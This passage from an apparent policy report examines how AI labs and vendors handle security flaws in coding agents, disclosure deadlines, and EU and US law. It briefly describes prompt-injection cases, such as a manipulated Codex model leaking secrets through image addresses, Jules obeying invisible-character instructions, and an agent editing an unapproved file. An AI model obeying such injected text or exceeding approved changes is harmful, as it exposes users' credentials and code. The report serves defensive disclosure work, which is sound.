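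It isn't clear whether OpenAI fixed the flaw. The Zero Day Initiative hasn't updated the advisory since the day it appeared. beagleworks' *OpenAI Codex CHANGELOG Viewer* (2026) collects OpenAI's release notes, and the notes for the next three versions, up to early May, don't mention a fix to JavaScript isolation. OpenAI could have fixed it without announcing it, or in a later version.

OpenAI handled the Zero Day Initiative's next reports very differently, fixing two of the Codex flaws from Pwn2Own after receiving them on 2 June. The Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes a flaw involving a project's configuration files, and its *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes one involving the arguments that Codex passed to Git. Each flaw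 has a CVE, and the advisories came out on 10 September.

Both attacks required the victim to open a malicious folder. The rejected report described much the same condition, so it probably wasn't the reason for the refusal in April. The affected component may have made the difference, or OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a second public dispute, especially over flaws already demonstrated at a contest.

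In July, OpenAI also assigned a CVE to a flaw that an attacker could exploit through prompt injection. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026) describes how the Codex app for macOS loaded images from web addresses in the model's answers, so a manipulated model could send a secret to an attacker by putting it in such an address. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had closed Cymulate's report about writable settings, saying that prompt injection was out of scope.

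### How long should a vendor get?

Organisations that report flaws disagree on how long to wait before publishing, and two of them announced much shorter deadlines in November 2026.

| Organisation | Deadline in late 2026 | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, extendable | – |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days; 30 to 90 if an earlier patch failed | – |
| Google's Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027; 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
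| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others |
| OpenAI | No fixed deadline | – |

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, used to allow users another 30 days to install a patch. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that it stopped because language models now help attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra month gave users "a false sense of secrecy". Project Zero is also finding several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. It will publish on the deadline whether or not a fix exists. The deadline will be the same for mild and serious flaws because attackers can find both equally easily.

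Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives a similar reason. The old 90-day timeline was based on the assumption that two people were unlikely to find the same bug independently, but Anthropic is seeing this happen more often as models improve. It will still agree to longer timelines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

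These deadlines are less strict in practice than they look. In June, VulnCheck counted ten Anthropic findings that were still unpublished after the company's 90-day limit. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it was still holding overdue reports of serious flaws and gave the affected maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had already passed the 90-day limit, which is three times as long as the new one.

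Independent researchers set their own deadlines, which vary even more. Mindgard waited seven months before publishing the git.exe flaw in Cursor. But Mindgard's *OpenAI Codex CLI Model Provider Configuration Remote Code Execution* (2026) appeared on 20 January, four days after it reported that flaw to OpenAI. Those four days included a long weekend in the United States. Mindgard's timeline doesn't give a reason for the short wait, and OpenAI may have agreed to it.

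### Do the laboratories follow the standards they set for others?

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one policy for flaws they find in other people's software and another for reports about their own products.

| | Anthropic as reporter | Anthropic as vendor | OpenAI as reporter | OpenAI as vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for publication | 90 days, soon 30 or 45 | None | None | None |
| Who decides severity? | Usually the maintainer | Anthropic | OpenAI may publish if the two sides disagree | OpenAI |
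| Can the finder publish without the vendor's consent? | Yes, at the deadline | Anthropic asks for silence until it confirms in writing | Yes, in several situations | OpenAI asks for silence during work on a fix |

Anthropic writes in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* that it generally defers to the maintainer's assessment of severity, and it expects the same from people who report flaws in Claude Code. Its own fixes can also meet its new deadlines. For example, it took 16 days to patch the writable-settings flaw that Cymulate reported.

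The two policies differ most when a vendor refuses. From January, if a maintainer rejects Anthropic's report of a serious flaw, Anthropic will by default publish the details after 30 days. If the maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. A researcher whose report Anthropic has rejected gets no set date for publishing and, on a literal reading, may not contact a coordinator without permission.

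Anthropic also seems to count rejected reports differently when it finds the bugs itself. On its disclosure dashboard, it counts "won't fix" findings as confirmed vulnerabilities, giving the example of a real bug outside a project's threat model. It rejected GhostApproval on that same ground. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a bug can be real and still be outside a threat model. But by the dashboard's criteria, GhostApproval could well have counted as a confirmed vulnerability.

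The dashboard also shows that Anthropic has some of the same trouble getting flaws fixed as the researchers who write to it. Of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by 2 November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629, or about 12%. A low rate is understandable because many of those reports were recent and volunteers maintain many open-source projects, but a company that sells its coding agent has less excuse for being slow.

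OpenAI's policies differ more from one another. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) says the company normally publishes only with the vendor's consent, but may publish without it if the vendor is unlikely to take appropriate action or the two sides materially disagree about severity or patching. OpenAI may also take the flaw to national response teams or CISA. The Zero Day Initiative could have cited almost any of these provisions to justify publishing the Codex flaw.

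OpenAI also writes that it generally won't take part in bug bounty programmes when it reports flaws to other companies. If a company replied that a flaw was outside the scope of its bounty, OpenAI would presumably ask when the fix was coming, as the Zero Day Initiative did.

Google applies the strictest standard when it reports flaws to other vendors, though its record of handling reports about its own products is mixed. It fixed GhostApproval in Antigravity in 85 days but had made no decision about the Gemini CLI sandbox after 90 days, when Project Zero would normally have published. Under a trial begun in 2025, Project Zero also announces within a week that it has reported a flaw to a vendor (Project Zero, 2019, since updated). A researcher who did this with a Claude Code flaw would break Anthropic's rule against disclosing that a vulnerability exists.

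A deadline is easier to meet when the report is good. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero's policy assumes high-quality reports, and that vendors can reasonably treat poor ones differently. A vendor that promised to answer every report within 30 days would spend much of its time on poor ones like those that led curl to close its bounty. It could still promise a date for reports it has reproduced. OpenAI, for example, had reproduced the Codex flaw a week before rejecting it.

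### Rehberger's month of disclosures

Johann Rehberger published a flaw in an AI product every day in August 2025, in a series he called the Month of AI Bugs. Publishing so many at once let him show that different companies were making the same mistakes.

He recorded discouraging responses in two of these cases. Many of Windsurf's flaws reappeared in Antigravity that November. He had also shown that Google's agent Jules would follow instructions written in invisible characters. Embrace The Red reports that he first raised this weakness when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, and that Google had never addressed it in the Gemini models or the service through which other products use them. Antigravity therefore had it too.

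Rehberger named Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI as more mature agents with a better record of security and patching than Antigravity. So publicity may have helped with some products, but three months of it didn't stop Google from shipping flaws that were already public on his blog.

When Rehberger wrote about Antigravity, he left out the working attack text, told users which settings to change and suggested they consider other products for now. He planned to publish further flaws once Google had fixed them or refused to, or once his deadlines had passed.

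### Should anyone publish an unpatched flaw?

Software companies have long objected when others publish flaws in their products. In January 2015, Google published details of flaws in Microsoft's software two days before Microsoft had planned to release a patch, though waiting those two days would have done users little harm. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reports that Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response team, publicly criticised Google's tactics.

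Vendors raised subtler objections when Project Zero consulted them in 2026. They said that engineers will fix a flaw with a public deadline before a more serious flaw without one, and that a vendor facing deadlines it can't meet may stop trying to meet them. Project Zero responded by phasing in its shorter deadlines over 14 months.

A simple model shows what the main disagreement is about. Let *q* be the chance that attackers know about the flaw, or will find it, while it stays secret. Let *s* be the share of users who would protect themselves after a public warning, and *L* the total harm if attackers know and nobody is protected. Assume that publication informs every attacker. Then

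- expected harm if the flaw stays secret = *q* × *L*
- expected harm after publication = (1 − *s*) × *L*

Publishing a flaw does less harm than keeping it secret when the share of users who act on the warning is greater than the chance that attackers would not have found the flaw themselves. If there is a 20% chance that attackers will find it, more than 80% of users would have to act on the warning, which almost never happens. If the chance is 70%, just over 30% would be enough.

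*q* stays fairly low while a vendor is working on a patch, because the flaw only has to stay secret until the patch is out. If the vendor has refused to fix it, there is no patch to wait for and *q* keeps rising, faster now that AI models help people find the same bugs. The refusal therefore strengthens the case for publishing more than the severity of the flaw does. The model also leaves out the chance that publicity will change the vendor's mind, as may have happened with git.exe.

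But publication protects only users who can do something about the flaw. Rehberger's readers could turn off automatic execution in Antigravity. Codex users who read the Zero Day Initiative's advisory learned only that they should use the product less, and few people stop using their main tool because of one warning. A notice that names the risky feature and the setting that turns it off, without a working attack, raises *s* a lot and helps attackers less than a full description would, though a skilled attacker might still work out the rest.

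When a vendor has reproduced a flaw and refused to fix it, publishing a notice of this kind seems better than silence. Publishing full technical details is harder to justify while users are still exposed, except perhaps when the vendor denies that the behaviour exists and outsiders need the details to check.

### Have attackers used the published flaws?

There is little public evidence of attacks. GCVE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) describes how older versions of Codex ran commands from a hostile project's settings without asking. In April 2026, CISA judged that attackers could automate this attack and gain full control, but it recorded only a demonstration. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) noted that month that the flaw wasn't in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. CISA also knew of no attacks using the Gemini CLI flaw that scored 10, and the Zero Day Initiative mentions none in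 its Codex advisory.

The February 2026 attack on Cline's workflows is the clearest exception. It exploited a kind of mistake that researchers were reporting to vendors at the time, and it shows that attackers are interested in coding agents.

The lack of recorded attacks is weaker evidence that a flaw hasn't been exploited if the vendor rejected it. CISA lists exploited vulnerabilities by CVE, and most rejected flaws don't have one, so they couldn't appear in the catalogue even if attackers were using them. An attacker who steals a developer's password through an agent can also log in with it weeks later from another machine, and investigators may never find out how it was stolen.

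## Does the law require vendors to fix or disclose these flaws?

Until recently, the law rarely specified how a vendor should handle a report like Noor's. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is changing this for software sold there. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are using. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to deal with flaws that nobody has exploited yet, and publish information about the ones they fix. Manufacturers that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The United States has no equivalent law.

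### Which coding agents does the Act cover?

The Act covers software that connects to a device or network and that a company supplies in the EU as part of its business, even for free. A manufacturer without an office in the EU has the same duties. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, guidance from the European Commission confirms that software people install and run themselves is covered, while a web application they use only through a browser normally isn't. A coding agent installed on a developer's laptop is therefore covered.

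The agent's model usually runs on a remote server. Remote processing counts as part of the product if the manufacturer is responsible for the software's design and the product would lose one of its functions without it. Claude Code can do very little without Anthropic's models, so the service that runs them probably counts. An agent that relies on another company's model is a harder case. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), from the German security firm Schutzwerk, says a manufacturer should assess an outside storage service as it would any component, and the same approach would make sense for an outside model.

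Codex and Gemini CLI are open source, but that doesn't necessarily exempt them from the Act. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that free open-source software can still be covered if its maker uses it to earn money from other products or services. An agent that brings customers to its maker's paid models seems to fit that description.

The Commission published the guidance on 27 July 2026. It didn't change any of the dates and isn't binding, but Jones Day (2026) expects the national authorities that enforce the Act to rely on it. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that there were still no official technical standards that manufacturers could follow to be presumed compliant.

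### The duty to report exploited flaws

A manufacturer has to report a vulnerability if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. The report goes to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in three stages:

1. An early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation.
2. A fuller notification within 72 hours.
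3. A final report no later than 14 days after a fix or workaround is available.

The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do about it. If the manufacturer takes too long, the response team can tell users instead.

Few of the disputes over coding agents would trigger this duty, because the researchers mostly attacked their own machines. Schutzwerk reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, doesn't consider a published attack enough to trigger it without evidence that someone has used the attack. The 24 hours begin when the manufacturer is reasonably certain that the flaw has been exploited, and ENISA's reporting platform doesn't record that time for exploited flaws, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. A vendor could therefore delay the deadline by investigating slowly, although the guidance expects it to assess suspicious signs promptly.

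Once attackers exploit a flaw, the vendor must report the attacks even if it closed the original report of the flaw as Informative. According to Addleshaw Goddard, this duty continues after the vendor stops supporting the product. Google, for example, would probably still have to report attacks that used the unpatched Plugin4Shell flaw in Gemini CLI.

The reporting system may change again. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a separate proposal to combine incident reports under several EU laws. The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, was still discussing the proposal's cybersecurity provisions in June 2026.

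### What will the Act require from December 2027?

The wider duties cover both the product and the way its maker handles flaws. A manufacturer will have to:

- Release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings.
- Remedy vulnerabilities "without delay", in proportion to the risk.
- Publish information about vulnerabilities it has fixed.
- Run a coordinated disclosure policy and provide a contact address for reports.
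- Let users contact it by some means other than an automated tool.

The last requirement might have got Mindgard a faster answer from Cursor.

Products already on the EU market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from these wider duties until their makers substantially modify them. According to Orrick, even then the maker doesn't have to bring the whole product into compliance. Vendors add new tools and connections to coding agents so often that many would probably lose the exemption fairly soon, at least for the parts that change. But an old flaw in an unchanged part could remain outside the wider duties for years.

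The three cases below assume that Tern came onto the market after the deadline.

### Case 1: the vendor says the flaw is outside its threat model

Tern's maker closes Noor's report because the company doesn't try to protect users who open hostile projects. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition doesn't mention the vendor's threat model, so Noor has almost certainly found a vulnerability under the Act.

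What the manufacturer has to do next depends on the risk. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a staff document that isn't an official position, says manufacturers don't have to patch every vulnerability. For a minor one, they might only need to document it or advise users to change a setting. The manufacturer assesses the risk itself, but the assessment has to cover the product's intended purpose and any reasonably foreseeable use. According to Orrick, the guidance says a manufacturer can't base its assessment on its own risk tolerance, its commercial strategy or the cost of a fix.

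The manufacturer's best reply would be that opening a stranger's project is misuse. Under the Act, a product must be secure in foreseeable use, but for foreseeable misuse the manufacturer mainly has to warn users about significant risks. The Commission's FAQ gives the example of a product whose instructions require a secure network, so that connecting it to an insecure one might be misuse. Tern's manual could similarly tell developers to open only projects they trust.

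But a product's intended purpose includes the uses its maker advertises. If the company promotes Tern as a quick way to understand unfamiliar code, it can hardly call opening unfamiliar code misuse. Schutzwerk also interprets the guidance to mean that a vendor can't use a vague disclaimer to make customers responsible for an unresolved design problem. On that reading, Cursor's shared-responsibility argument wouldn't by itself excuse a flaw like the one involving git.exe.

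The Act also requires products to protect programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user". This could matter in a case like GhostApproval, where the user approved a change to one file and the agent changed another. The Act doesn't define authorisation, so a regulator or court would have to decide whether a click on a misleading prompt counts. The vendor probably couldn't rely on the click alone.

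Noor has no right to read the maker's risk assessment, but a national authority can demand it. The Act lets her report the flaw voluntarily to a national response team or ENISA. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* said in October 2026 that its platform didn't yet accept voluntary reports.

### Case 2: the vendor fixes the flaw silently

The law is much clearer on disclosure. Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the vulnerability, the affected product, the impact, the severity and what users should do. It may delay publication if publishing would do more harm than good, but only until users can install the update. That should rarely take long for a product that updates automatically, though the Act doesn't specify a number of days.

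This rule would probably have required Anthropic to tell users about the server-name flaw in Claude Code's network filter, though the company could have waited a few weeks. The rule doesn't require a CVE identifier or a CVSS score, so a notice on the company's website might be enough.

A vendor could still try to avoid the duty by describing the change as a general improvement. That label shouldn't matter if the old version contained a flaw that attackers could exploit. But an authority that never hears about the change has no reason to ask for the vendor's records, so researchers who compare old and new versions will still be useful.

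### Case 3: the flaw is in a hosted agent

Suppose Tern's maker also offers Tern Cloud, an agent that runs entirely on the company's servers and that customers open in a browser. A researcher finds that hidden instructions can make it reveal another customer's code. If Tern Cloud is a separate service, the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't apply. Another EU law, NIS2, requires medium-sized and large cloud providers to manage security risks and report incidents, which is different from having to publish each flaw they fix.

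The Act could cover Tern Cloud if the installed version of Tern sends long tasks to it, but only to the extent that the hosted service performs one of the installed product's functions. A customer who uses Tern Cloud without the installed version would not be using a covered product, even if both kinds of customer share the same servers.

It is less clear whether the law covers other parts of the vendor's infrastructure. Orrick says the guidance excludes a manufacturer's internal build pipelines, which would presumably exclude the workflow that OpenAI had to repair in its own Codex repository. Orrick also says the systems that distribute security updates are excluded, whereas Schutzwerk treats a manufacturer's update service as part of the product. This disagreement matters because an attacker who controls an update service can reach every user.

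### Does the EU's AI Act fill the gaps?

The law does little to require vendors to fix or disclose these flaws. The AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty mainly concerns threats such as theft, leaks and unauthorised access. An approval prompt that names the wrong file is a flaw in the software around the model, so the duty doesn't clearly cover it.

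Prompt injection is a closer case, because a model's tendency to follow hidden text is a property of the model. These companies also have to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks. That duty might cover an injection that could cause damage on a very large scale, but almost certainly not one that steals a single developer's password.

The companies must also report serious incidents, which involve harm such as death, major property damage or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A hijacked agent could cause such an incident, but a researcher's warning that it might do so doesn't count as one.

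The AI Act has broader security requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, and a product can satisfy them by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. Coding agents aren't normally in this category. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, another provision linking the two laws took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission has said it may publish guidance on how the laws overlap.

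### What does US law require?

No general federal law requires software companies to fix flaws or tell users about them, and no federal rule deals specifically with security flaws in coding agents. Several narrower measures could still affect vendors.

| Measure | Does it bind the vendor? | What it can do about a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Federal purchasing terms | Yes, if the contract includes them | Require secure development and a process for handling reports |
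| CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws | No, it binds federal agencies | Make agencies patch or stop using a product |
| CISA's Secure by Design pledge | No | Record a public promise to disclose flaws and improve security |
| Federal Trade Commission's powers | Yes | Act against unfair or deceptive security practices |

A vendor's duties to the government now depend more on which agency is buying. From 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to get software suppliers to state that they followed secure development practices, and the practices listed on the standard form included running a vulnerability disclosure programme. In January 2026, the office withdrew the general requirement and let agencies decide what to ask for.

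The catalogue puts indirect pressure on vendors, since few want a large customer to stop using their product. But a flaw the vendor has rejected may not qualify for listing, even if attackers are using it, because CISA requires both a CVE and a clear remedy.

Companies that signed CISA's 2024 Secure by Design pledge promised to publish a disclosure policy and to issue CVEs promptly for at least those serious flaws that customers have to act to patch or that attackers have exploited. A flaw in an agent that updates itself might meet neither condition, so the vendor could fix it without telling anyone and still keep the pledge. CISA can't fine a company that breaks the pledge.

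The Federal Trade Commission can take enforcement action against vendors for unfair or deceptive practices. In 2013, it settled a case against the phone maker HTC, which it accused of several failures, including having no process for handling outsiders' vulnerability reports. The settlement required HTC to release patches. To count as unfair, a practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A vendor would probably argue that users could have avoided the harm by refusing to trust a folder, but that argument is weak if the prompt misled them. The Commission could also call it deceptive to advertise a sandbox as blocking all unapproved connections while knowing that it doesn't. It takes up relatively few such cases, usually after a product has been on sale for some time.

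### What can large customers get by contract?

A large customer doesn't have to wait for a regulator. The Cyber Resilience Act explicitly leaves buyers free to demand more than the legal minimum, and Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers to secure information about vulnerabilities in their own contracts with suppliers. A company buying thousands of licences for a coding agent could ask for:

- Notice of every security fix, including automatic ones, with the affected versions and dates.
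- A written threat model that says whether hostile projects, MCP servers and text from strangers are in scope.
- A deadline for a decision after the vendor has reproduced a flaw.
- An explanation when the vendor lowers a flaw's severity or declines to fix it.
- A named person to contact, and the right to cancel if the vendor won't fix a serious flaw.

The threat model should be one of the easier documents to request, because from December 2027 manufacturers covered by the wider duties will need a written risk assessment for the authorities anyway. They must also tell users about the product's intended security environment and any foreseeable circumstances that could create significant risks. But the Act doesn't entitle customers to the full assessment, so buyers who want to know how the vendor reached its conclusions must negotiate for it.

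Notice of fixes is most useful to companies that pin their software to a particular version. A vendor may reasonably refuse to give a customer details of a flaw before a patch is ready, since each extra person who knows could leak them. It has less reason to refuse once the patch is out. But if the contract keeps the notice confidential, smaller customers with the same software learn nothing from it.

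A contract can also leave the customer with little compensation, because software suppliers commonly limit what they owe for breaking it. A refund of licence fees wouldn't cover the cost of a stolen production password. The right to cancel may be more useful, provided the customer can switch to another agent.
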